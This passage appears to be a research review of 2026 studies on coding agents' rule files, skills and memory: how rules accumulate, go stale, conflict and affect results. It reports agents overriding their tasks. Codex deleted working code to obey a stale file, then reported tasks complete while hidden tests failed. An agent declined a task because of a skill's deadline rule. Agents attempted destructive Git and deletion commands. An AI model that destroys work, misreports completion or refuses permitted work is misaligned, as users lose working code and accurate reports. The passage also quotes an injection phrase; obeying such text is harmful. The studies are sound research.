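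Of the developers, 72% said they have AI generate rules and then refine them, and 48% said they add rules when the AI makes mistakes. Developers and AI therefore probably wrote most of the text together.

Of 1,540 changes to rules, 511 had an identifiable reason. More than half of these extended the rules to new parts of the project or added background information. Only nine removed obsolete or redundant rules. When people corrected an AI error, they added a rule in 22 of 32 cases and edited an existing one in seven.

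Corrections made up 6% of the changes with an identifiable reason, yet 78% of the developers named them as a reason for changing rules. Cai and colleagues suggest that annoying mistakes are more memorable than routine additions. People may also leave the AI's mistake out of the commit message, in which case many corrections would be counted among the changes without an identifiable reason.

Deletions were especially hard to explain. Of the 1,540 changes, 296 were deletions, and only 26 of those had an identifiable reason. When people delete rules, they rarely leave a record that would help someone decide whether to restore them.

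Adding a rule also tends to improve compliance quickly. Across 160 rules that the researchers could check, an average of 49% of relevant work complied before the rule was added or changed, and 72% complied afterwards. Compliance peaked at 76% in the commit that changed the rule and fell to about 65% four or five commits later. Some of the initial rise probably came from developers fixing the code themselves in the same commit. Either way, the person who adds a rule sees an improvement straight away, while the drawbacks of a longer file are spread over many later sessions.

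### A rule set that levelled off

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a small deployment at Microsoft that had a different pattern, at least for a few weeks. The agents worked on a platform of more than 35 services. When a reviewer pointed out a mistake that was likely to recur, an engineer turned the comment into a rule. Other rules came from automated reviews, production errors and problems the system found itself.

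| Week | Sessions so far | Behavioural rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 |

Aggarwal and Ghalaty say growth slowed because the rules already covered the most common mistakes. That is reasonable, and Schulz found something similar in organisations. But the final week had only two sessions, too few to establish that growth had stopped.

The count levelled off because the team added fewer rules, not because it removed any. Each rule came with its reason and a link to the event behind it, so the team had much of the information that Chakrabarti considers necessary for safe deletion, but its policy was to add and refine rules without removing them.

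The study reports that after the team added rules against nine types of mistake, none of them recurred across 74 "exposures". An exposure was any later session, including those spent investigating incidents, so the agent may have had no chance to repeat the mistake. The study also had no comparison group without the rules.

The team found one contradiction. An early rule required agents to dispose of every temporary resource after use, while a later one prohibited them from disposing of a certain kind of network client. The engineers narrowed the early rule, which resolved the contradiction without lengthening the list.

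## What does an agent do when an inherited rule is out of date or conflicts with its task?

People often leave old rules in place because they aren't sure which ones are safe to delete, so later agents inherit some *stale rules*, which no longer match the code, the task or the current model's behaviour. A rule that describes code that has since changed can lead an agent to write the wrong code, while a warning about a mistake that current models no longer make mostly takes up space. A sound rule can also conflict with the task at hand or with another rule.

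### When the file misdescribes the code

Large, well-maintained projects have stale rules too. Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that after the database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a skill file for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days. In OpenAI's Codex repository, an instruction to update a document stayed in an AGENTS.md file for 24 days after someone deleted the document.

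Xu and Wu tested this with 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Each feature required four or five choices between two conventions, such as whether to report progress with `print` or with a logging library. The existing code always used one convention, and the instruction file required the other. For each kind of choice, the file required one convention in some projects and the other convention in the rest, so an agent's own preference for logging, for example, couldn't explain the results. Xu and Wu made the instruction files for the experiment rather than using notes that an agent had written in an earlier session.

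Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) worked on every project twice under each of two conditions, for 320 runs in all. In one condition, the user's personal instruction file contained an extra sentence telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" wherever documentation and code disagreed, and to list each disagreement in its final reply.

| | Claude Code, without the sentence | Claude Code, with it | Codex, without the sentence | Codex, with it |
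|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the sentence, the agents followed the stale file in 90.1% of all choices. Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict and followed the file anyway. In one reply, it described the existing modules as going against CLAUDE.md, so it apparently thought the code was wrong rather than the file. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict, and in a quarter of its runs it rewrote working code to match the file. Those 20 runs removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

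Claude Code made exceptions for choices about how to store money and how to handle configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time.

### Why the file wins

Xu and Wu attribute this to the different ways the model receives the file and the code. In Claude Code, the user message that contains CLAUDE.md opens with an instruction to follow the file exactly. The model sees existing code only as tool output, after the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output because an attacker can plant text such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or a file. The same training would lead the model to rank an outdated line in CLAUDE.md above the code it once described. Codex followed the file even more often without the opening instruction, so that wording isn't needed to produce the effect.

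The success of the extra sentence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Xu and Wu did not vary how the rule reached the model, and telling the model clearly what to do about a disagreement would probably help whatever the cause.

The sentence also has a risk that couldn't show up in the experiment, because the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. Suppose the ferry company wants to replace `print` with logging and starts by adding the new rule to CLAUDE.md. Most of the code still uses `print`, so the sentence would lead agents to keep using it. An agent that sees only a rule and some contrary code can't tell which is out of date, just as Copilot can't tell from its citations whether a mismatch calls for a new note or a corrected pull request. Asking the agent to report each disagreement is therefore the safer half of the fix, because a person can then decide which source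 to correct.

### Six weeks of lessons in one repository

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tested whether rules and checks were still needed after the failures that prompted them. It is a case study of the researcher's own repository, which holds text documents and small Python scripts for job applications, language study and personal administration. Three agent tools edited the repository daily from 4 September to 15 October 2026. Whenever an agent made a mistake that could plausibly recur, the policy was to add a written rule or an automatic check and log the reason. Agents needed the owner's approval to change a rule, so they did not write the rules unsupervised.

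The resulting record contains 118 failures, including three from just outside the six weeks:

| Kind of failure | Failures | Recurred after the fix | Did not recur for at least a week | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Failure of the agent software or model provider | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Syncing and simultaneous edits | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
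| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Broken rule | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk to secrets or privacy | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 16 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 118 | 39 | 8 | 71 |

Stale documentation was the largest category, but 35 of its 48 cases came from two audits on a single day. Without that day, it would account for 13 failures out of 83. The recurrence figures are also hard to interpret, because 53 of the fixes were less than a week old when the study ended.

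On 24 September, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that have to change together. Outdated counts of skills and scripts appeared next, and new checks fixed those on 3 October. After that, documents referred to renamed scripts by their old names. Each check stopped the error it was written for, but within nine days documents had gone out of date in some other way.

Some fixes caused new problems. A hook meant to block dangerous commands stopped 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite the project's shared history, but it also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a dangerous command. A timer meant to keep agents from editing outdated copies repeatedly set aside and restored files while agents were working on them, which sometimes caused conflicts.

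### What happened when the main file had a size limit

The rule file AGENTS.md grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then added a check that limited its size. The file was down to 1,927 words by the end of that day and 1,435 when the study ended.

Many of the rules moved into skills and into rule files for particular folders, and the total length of all the rules rose from 4,921 words at the start to 17,366 on day 18, four days after the limit took effect. A manual clean-up on day 20 cut the total by 32%, to 11,877 words. By day 41 it had risen to 15,122, about three times the starting figure.

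Moving rules into skills is still worthwhile, because an agent then loads them only for relevant tasks. But somebody has to keep all 15,000 words accurate, and a rule in a rarely used skill can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices.

### How many stale statements an audit finds

Once a month, an agent with read-only access audited the repository's documents by comparing them with its files and history. To measure how well this worked, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi took a copy of the repository from just before a batch of corrections and used those corrections to list 47 statements known to be stale. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also planted 20 errors, then ran the audit three times with each of three models.

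Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, finding an average of 49.6% of the real stale statements. Its three runs together found 30 of the 47. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 41.1%, possibly because it handed the reading to helpers that used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which averaged 26.2% by itself. All nine runs missed the same 12 statements. At least 93% of the findings in every run were correct.

These figures may overstate how well the audit works. An earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of the 47 statements, so the list is biased towards errors that such audits can find. The planted errors were easier to find, and Sonnet found 80% of them. Across all the models, the audits found every incorrect schedule, because another document directly contradicted it, but only a third of the false descriptions of what a script did. An outdated rule is therefore much easier to find when another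 file contradicts it.

### Replaying old failures without their fixes

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then chose five past failures and made two copies of the repository for each. One copy was in the state just before the fix, and the other had only that fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times in each copy:

| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
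|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving counts out of date after adding a skill | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a Git command | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a job would take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

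Three of the four failures that the researcher could test did not happen even without the fix. This is limited evidence that lessons can outlast the problems they were written for, because only the test about reversed decisions removed a written rule and gave the agent a chance to make the mistake. In the cover-letter test, both copies contained a written ban on the dash. In the Git test, the agent saved the notes another way and never came close to running the dangerous command, so the hook could still be useful later.

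Three runs are also very few, since an agent that makes a mistake half the time would not make it in any of the three about one time in eight. The 30 sessions together took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so ten times as many would have cost about $35.

The test also doesn't establish that newer models are the reason. The original mistakes happened with Claude Opus models in a different agent tool, and the reconstructed tasks may have lacked whatever triggered them. Tests with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, slightly support the newer-model explanation. They used the forbidden dash in 2 of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used it in none of 12. The rule about time estimates made no visible difference to Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated badly in two of three runs both with and without it.

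All of this evidence comes from one person's repository. That person also wrote most of the fixes, chose which failures to replay, and settled disagreements about how to classify them. The study gives reason to suspect that some rules are obsolete, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

An obsolete rule is hard to spot from an agent's behaviour because the agent appears to obey it perfectly. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish obedience from coincidence by withholding a rule and checking whether models acted in line with it anyway. They tested 12 models on realistic coding jobs with 25 to 35 rules each. The models complied in 72.1% to 85.9% of cases overall, but every model did worse on rules that went against its usual behaviour, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. A language model judged most of the cases, and replacing it changed many of the verdicts,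 so the gap is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### When a new rule contradicts existing code

A team that adopts a new rule needs agents to follow it even though all the old code goes against it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested whether agents do this, using a small web service for tracking tasks. The agent had to add an endpoint, an address at which the service answers requests. The hidden tests accepted either of two ways of writing it. For example, the endpoint could return a task's identifier as a number or as text.

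When agents had no guidance and all the existing endpoints used the opposite of what the agents usually chose, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials.

The researchers then picked a target for the new endpoint and made all six existing endpoints do the opposite. They compared several kinds of guidance, using two agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol) and two of the design choices. A trial succeeded if the new endpoint passed the tests and matched the target. With no guidance, none of 60 trials succeeded. With a code example that demonstrated the target, 38 succeeded, compared with 59 with a written rule and all 60 with both. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in every trial with the example alone, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never followed the example when the choice concerned identifiers.

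The written rule included a statement that it "takes precedence" over the existing code, and the example did not, so the comparison isn't quite between telling and showing. An example with the same statement might have worked just as well. The result does support stating which source should take precedence.

In a separate test, all 60 trials succeeded when the rule was in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, the same result as when it was in the task description. In four real open-source projects, putting a rule in one of these files raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

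In both this study and Xu and Wu's, the file required one convention, the code used another, and the agents usually followed the file. That was what the team wanted in this study, but it was a mistake in Xu and Wu's. If a team can count on agents to adopt a new rule that conflicts with all the existing code, it should expect them to keep following that rule when it goes out of date.

Deleting a bad rule may not be enough either. Once agents have followed it throughout one part of a project, later agents will probably copy the code it produced. Zhu and colleagues found that agents mostly copy patterns from the same part of a project. When three existing task files used a pattern, agents adopted it for a new task endpoint in 347 of 360 trials. When the three files were in a neighbouring part of the service and the task files used a different pattern, agents adopted the neighbouring pattern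 in only 13.

### When a rule conflicts with the task or another rule

An inherited rule can stop an agent from doing its job. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's test of time estimates, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined the task in all six runs because a skill told agents to stop and ask before non-essential work when a deadline was close. The repository copies were several days old, but the agent took the date from the computer's clock, so the deadlines looked more urgent than they had been.

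Agents seem to give rules in project files about as much priority as the user's own request. In a small trial with nine older models and four invented conflicts, Huang and colleagues found that project files, system prompts and user requests tied for the highest priority, ahead of descriptions of tools and skills. Only six of the nine models individually showed exactly this order, so a given agent may not follow it.

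In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) reports a more damaging clash, found by accident. Dhuri wrote a 278-word rule file for small web services and compared agents' work with that file, with no file, and with a neutral file of about the same length. One rule required any operation that a caller might repeat, such as a payment, to check for an *idempotency key*. The caller sends this code with a request so that repeating it doesn't, for instance, charge a ferry passenger twice. Another rule told agents to implement exactly what each task asked for.

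The tasks did not mention idempotency keys. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (an agent running a DeepSeek model) mostly built what the task described, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex required a key on operations where the task didn't specify one. The hidden tests never sent a key, so the service rejected their requests, and Codex's pass rate fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. Codex passed every test with the neutral file, so the drop was caused by the content of the rules, not the presence of a file.

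Codex did not notice a problem. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rule file, it reported that the task was complete and its own tests passed, but more than half of the hidden tests failed. Its own tests passed because Codex had written them for a service that required the key.

The fall in Codex's score overstates how badly it behaved. The file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, which makes requiring a key on every repeatable operation a defensible choice. Dhuri acknowledges that the hidden tests follow the researcher's own interpretation of the rule. The 11 steps came from four projects in which later steps built on the first mistake. Each agent also ran only once on each project, so Codex might read the rule differently next time. Still, one of the four agents built something different after reading the same 278 words, and a team would have trouble predicting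 that from the file.

### Why a larger study found no effect from conflicting rules

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions to test features of rule files separately. The test rule required every new or changed function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`, and a program checked each function. No agent wrote this comment without the rule, so any compliance was due to the file.

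| What varied | Share of functions that complied |
|---|---|
| File length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule, in five steps from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| One file, two files, or two files plus files for particular folders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Conflicting instruction in another file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

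None of these differences was statistically significant. McMillan found that the data fit "no effect" better than an effect by a factor of roughly 10 for length and 20 for conflict. The evidence on position and number of files is weaker and does not rule out effects of up to about six percentage points.

The task affected compliance much more than the layout of the file did. Compliance was 71.3% when agents built a new analytics page and 45.1% when they reworked an existing sidebar. It also tended to fall as an agent wrote more functions in one session, though McMillan noticed this only during the analysis and the pattern varied between tasks.

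The conflict in this study was mild. The second file told agents to keep function bodies readable and not to put ordinary comments inside them. The test rule specified an exact comment and cited an internal audit system as the reason, so an agent could easily treat it as an exception to the general advice. An extra comment also doesn't change what the program does. In Dhuri's study, by contrast, the choice between the rules could cause a test to fail, because an idempotency key decides whether a service accepts a request.

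The studies also tested different agents. McMillan tested only Claude Code, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code's score also barely changed in Dhuri's study, where almost all of the loss came from Codex. The two studies would have looked much more alike if Dhuri had tested only Claude Code. Xu and Wu studied a conflict between a file and the code, which McMillan's experiment did not include.

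### What happens as rules multiply

McMillan found that a longer rule file doesn't distract Claude Code much from one simple instruction. The extra lines were typical rule-file content, but the study scored only the `// @tracked` rule. It did not test whether an agent can follow everything in a 500-line file, so it doesn't justify writing long files.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, write short texts under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules about such things as length, required words and the exact opening, and scored them on every rule. By 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed all of them. This held whether the rules were formatted as a bulleted list, plain text, prose or a table, which agrees with McMillan's finding that layout matters little.

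The measure is very strict because an answer fails if it breaks even one rule. If a model follows each rule with probability *p*, independently of the others, it follows all *n* rules with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per rule, it would follow all 80 of 80 rules 45% of the time, and at 95%, less than 2% of the time. As rules are added, perfect answers can therefore disappear even if the model follows each rule as reliably as before.

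The same arithmetic applies to code. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o followed six coding-style rules given one at a time. GPT-4o always indented correctly, but it kept lines short enough only 86.8% of the time and followed the variable-name length rule 79.4% of the time. Multiplying all six rates gives a 68% chance of following every rule, even if having six at once causes no extra difficulty.

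Extra rules do seem to cause some difficulty, however. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark called IFScale, in which the best of 20 models included only 68% of 500 required words in a business report. Those models are now old, so current ones can probably handle more.

Part of the decline may come from conflicts between rules. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) gave models up to ten instructions and concluded that growing tension and conflict between the instructions was an important reason performance fell. If so, a short file with two incompatible rules could be worse than a longer one whose rules are compatible.

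Evidence from real projects suggests that agents don't neglect all rules equally. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* checked 2,053 instructions from projects' rule files against commits by coding agents. Mean compliance was 59.8%, but the agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Many instructions had only one or two relevant commits, which makes such extreme results more likely. But among instructions with at least five, 86.2% were still followed either every time or never. If agents had followed every rule at random 60% of the time, that figure would have been below 10%.

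Measurement errors probably exaggerate the split. In a manual check of 94 of the programs that tested compliance, 27 did not test their instruction correctly, often because they required the exact file name or value that the rule gave only as an example. Such a program would report a failure every time. The study also did not record whether the neglected instructions were stale, already contradicted by the code, or simply hard to follow.

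## Do self-written rules and playbooks improve an agent's work?

An agent can follow its rule file closely without doing better work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study led from ETH Zurich, compared coding agents on the same tasks with no rule file, with a file an agent had written, and with the file the project's developers had committed. Success rates hardly changed, but the files made the work more expensive.

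### No file, an agent's file or the developers' file

The researchers used two sets of Python tasks. In each task, the agent had to fix a bug or add a feature so that a set of tests would pass. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from 11 popular projects, none of which had a rule file from its developers. CtxBench, which the researchers built for the study, has 138 tasks from 12 less well-known projects that did have developer-written rule files. The researchers generated the agent-written files with each product's own set-up command, such as Claude Code's `/init`, so the agent that wrote the file had read the project but never worked on it.

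| Tasks solved (%) | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, no file | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| SWE-bench Lite, agent-written | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 | 48.3 |
| CtxBench, no file | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 59.6 |
| CtxBench, agent-written | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 | 57.8 |
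| CtxBench, developer-written | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 | 62.0 |

The agent-written files lowered the average by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on CtxBench, while the developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. The gap of about four points between the two kinds was significant, but only just (p = 0.038). The agent-written files also raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench, and these increases are very unlikely to be due to chance.

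All four models are older than the ones programmers use now. Each agent also attempted each task only once, so every CtxBench score has a standard error of about four points. The results are good evidence against a large benefit, but a benefit of two or three points could be real.

The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python projects, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a file, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. This extra work cost money but rarely changed the outcome. When the researchers cut the testing advice from the agent-written files, GPT-5.2's cost on CtxBench fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, with no significant change in how many tasks it solved.

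Much of what the agents wrote was also redundant. Three of the four models nearly always included an overview of the project's structure, but agents with an overview didn't reach the relevant files any sooner. When the researchers deleted all the other documentation from the CtxBench projects and retested every agent except Claude Code, the agent-written files improved performance by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. An agent that writes a file just by reading a project mostly repeats what the next agent could read for itself, so the file helps only if the original documentation is missing.

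The "developer-written" files may include some AI text, since a developer could have edited an agent's draft. But they were shorter than the agents' files, and an AI-text detector rated them much less likely to be machine-written.

### Why missing knowledge may not be the problem

Newer models gave a similar result in a smaller experiment. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17 tasks from three Python projects (15 of them for Claude Code). The agents worked with no guidance, with the project's AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with a folder of topic pages that they could consult. For two of the projects, the topic pages came from a much longer, automatically generated wiki. With three attempts per task, this produced 288 usable runs:

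| Runs that passed | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Topic pages to consult | 55.6% | 52.9% |

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that a study was too small, so Khatri also estimated how large a difference the study could have missed. In every comparison, the plausible difference was within 10 points for Claude Code and 15 points for Codex. Those ranges may be too narrow. On most tasks an agent either always passed or always failed, so guidance had little chance to change the outcome. In a simulation, the same design detected a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

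To find out why agents failed, Khatri examined runs that had failed only a few tests, since one more fact could most easily have turned those into passes. In one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that waited for a rejection and then retried. In another, the agent knew the relevant rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill at implementation rather than knowledge of the project. In 36 reruns of two of these tasks, across both agents and all three conditions, AGENTS.md never turned a failure into a pass.

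This conclusion applies best to general guides written in advance. Khatri leaves open whether notes for a specific task would help. After failing the first task, an agent might record a lesson such as "Refresh tokens before they expire", which might well help the next agent with a similar task.

### Faster work without a measured gain in quality

Rule files can save time even if they don't improve the result. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 small pull requests from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run time fell 28.6%, from 99 seconds to 70, and median output tokens fell 16.6%. Median total tokens barely changed, because most of the total is text that the model reads.

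Lulla and colleagues did not measure whether the code was correct. They did confirm that the agent had made a real attempt at each of 50 tasks they checked, so its speed on those tasks was not the result of skipping the work. They knew that the projects had committed the rule files, but did not establish who wrote them.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Gloaguen and colleagues, who also ran Codex with a GPT-5.2 model and found that developer-written files increased the number of steps. Lulla and colleagues limited their tasks to changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, while some CtxBench tasks were far larger. Lulla and colleagues suggest that the files save time by describing the project's structure, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested that idea directly and found no such effect.

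Khatri's study suggests a more specific explanation, which is that a file saves time when it includes a warning about something slow that the agent would otherwise have to discover. One project's AGENTS.md included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt. With the file in the prompt, it ran the suite 2.4 times, and the average attempt took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. On another project, whose tests were fast, Claude Code was slower with guidance. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after seeing the results.

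### Prohibitions and positive instructions

If most rules have no effect, an average across all of them could hide a few useful ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, tried to find those rules using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. They started with 18 hand-picked rules and removed one at a time, running the agent on 35 bug-fixing tasks after each removal. They counted a rule as having an effect if removing it changed the success rate by more than five percentage points.

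The three rules that helped were all prohibitions, against refactoring unrelated code, adding new dependencies and modifying unrelated files. Four rules hurt, all of them positive instructions to read the test files, follow the code style, handle edge cases or preserve compatibility. The other 11 had no clear effect. The rule against refactoring mattered most, since removing it lowered the success rate by 20 points.

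The pattern is plausible, because a prohibition can prevent a common mistake without adding work, while an instruction like "handle edge cases" has no obvious stopping point. But the statistical evidence is weak. Only the refactoring rule had a significant effect individually, and it would not be significant after correcting for testing 18 rules. The split between prohibitions and instructions also disappears if the threshold for an effect is ten points instead of five. The tests measured only whether the agent fixed a bug, so they couldn't show whether the style rule made its code match the project's style.

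In another experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested an agent on 58 tasks, with no rule file and with each of seven kinds. The agent solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules and between 56.9% and 63.8% with them. Randomly chosen public rule files and hand-picked rules both reached 63.8%, and rules meant for other kinds of software did slightly better than relevant ones. The researchers suggest that having rules makes the model work more carefully, whatever the rules are.

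Chance could explain much of this gain. None of the seven comparisons was statistically significant on its own, and the researchers rely on all seven having favoured rules. But all seven used the same no-rules score, so one unlucky run without rules would make every rule file look good. In the next experiment, on the same 58 tasks, the agent solved 60.3% with no rules, which is ten points higher than before and at least as high as the scores with four of the seven rule files.

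These rules came from people and public repositories, so the study can't show whether agents write good prohibitions. But it does suggest that the common practice of adding a prohibition after an agent makes a mistake is reasonable.

### Skills an agent writes before attempting the task

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* tested files that describe a whole project. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, which are narrower, on 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to natural science. Agents did worse with skills they had written than with none.

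Their test used two separate sessions. In the first, an agent read the task and looked around its files, then wrote one or more skills for that type of task, with instructions not to solve the task itself. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills available. The researchers compared the results with no skills and with curated skills, which people had supplied from public collections or their own expertise:

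| Tasks passed (%) | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills lowered benchmark scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8. In an earlier version of the benchmark, self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average. The agents in that version also wrote their guidance before attempting the task.

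The researchers read some of the runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened the skills. In one Claude Code run, the first agent worked out a correct solution but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. It was still writing the skill when the run ended.

Some skills stated errors as fact. One said that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres and included a script to convert them, and the agents that used it reported a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill warned against assuming millimetres. But the data must have been ambiguous, since the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to also accept answers based on millimetres.

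Unopened skills can explain why Codex and Gemini CLI gained nothing, but not why they lost 11 points. An agent that never reads a skill should do about as well as one that has none. Up to eight of the 261 planned runs for each agent were missing, but that could explain at most about three points. Some of the loss may therefore come from another difference between the conditions, so bad advice may not account for all 11 points.

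The benchmark also somewhat overstates the gains from curated skills, because its reviewers rejected tasks that were no easier with skills, leaving those where a good skill was likely to help. The gains varied by field, averaging 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering across 18 combinations of agent software and model. Models have probably already learned most of what a software engineering skill would contain.

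### Does experience become a reusable skill?

An agent that writes a skill after doing some work has more information to use. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that helps, using 30 families of related tasks. Each family has three learning tasks, such as debugging a small program with a clear error message. After these tasks, a separate model call received a summary of what the agent had done and detailed feedback from the tests, and could write or revise a skill. The researchers then froze the skills and gave the agent three harder tasks from the same family. One placed the problem inside a broader request, another included a tempting shortcut, and the last required the agent to combine several skills.

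They tested ten models in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Without skills, the models solved an average of 34.7% of the harder tasks. The table gives the average change from that figure:

| What the agent had | Average change (points) | Models that improved, stayed level, got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Skill written before any task | −2.6 | 3, 2, 5 |
| Skill from experience, revised only after failures | −2.6 | 1, 1, 8 |
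| Skill from experience, revised after every learning task | +0.4 | 5, 2, 3 |
| Curated skill, never revised | −2.4 | 2, 1, 7 |
| Curated skill, revised after every learning task | +0.8 | 4, 3, 3 |
| Summarised records of the learning tasks, with no skill | +2.9 | – |

These differences are small. Each model attempted 90 of the harder tasks, so a change of 0.4 points is less than one task per model. Still, there is no sign that the agents turned their experience into skills that helped much with the harder tasks.

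The skills helped with tasks the agents had already seen. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 38.9% of the learning tasks with no skills and 48.9% when it repeated them with skills based on its own experience. On the harder tasks, the same skills lowered its success rate from 37.8% to 32.2%. The skills apparently contained fixes for the learning tasks rather than methods that worked elsewhere.

Agents also did better with records of the learning tasks than with any kind of skill. The records included commands, edits and test results, and the model left some of these out when it turned the records into general advice. Similarly, on the simulated shop WebShop, raw records stayed useful after written lessons had stopped helping. When the researchers asked for more detail by requiring every skill revision to add a script or reference file, the skills grew but the agents did no better on average.

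Skills written by people aren't always useful. The curated skills performed much worse here than in SkillsBench, though Lei and colleagues had deliberately left them incomplete so that the agents would have something to learn.

### Copilot's trials with developers

The best results for agent-written notes come from ordinary use. GitHub ran A/B tests comparing Copilot with and without memory. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Comments from the code-review agent received positive feedback 77% of the time with memory and 75% without. GitHub reports a probability below 0.00001 that chance alone would produce differences this large.

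Agents wrote these notes while doing real work, so the trials test the question more directly than most of the laboratory studies. The change in merge rate is fairly large: the share of pull requests that developers did not merge fell from 17% to 10%. GitHub ran a separate test in which agents filled the memory by working on old tasks, with notes from abandoned branches added to make it less reliable. On later pull requests, memory improved the review agent's precision (the share of its comments that were right) by 3% and its recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4%.

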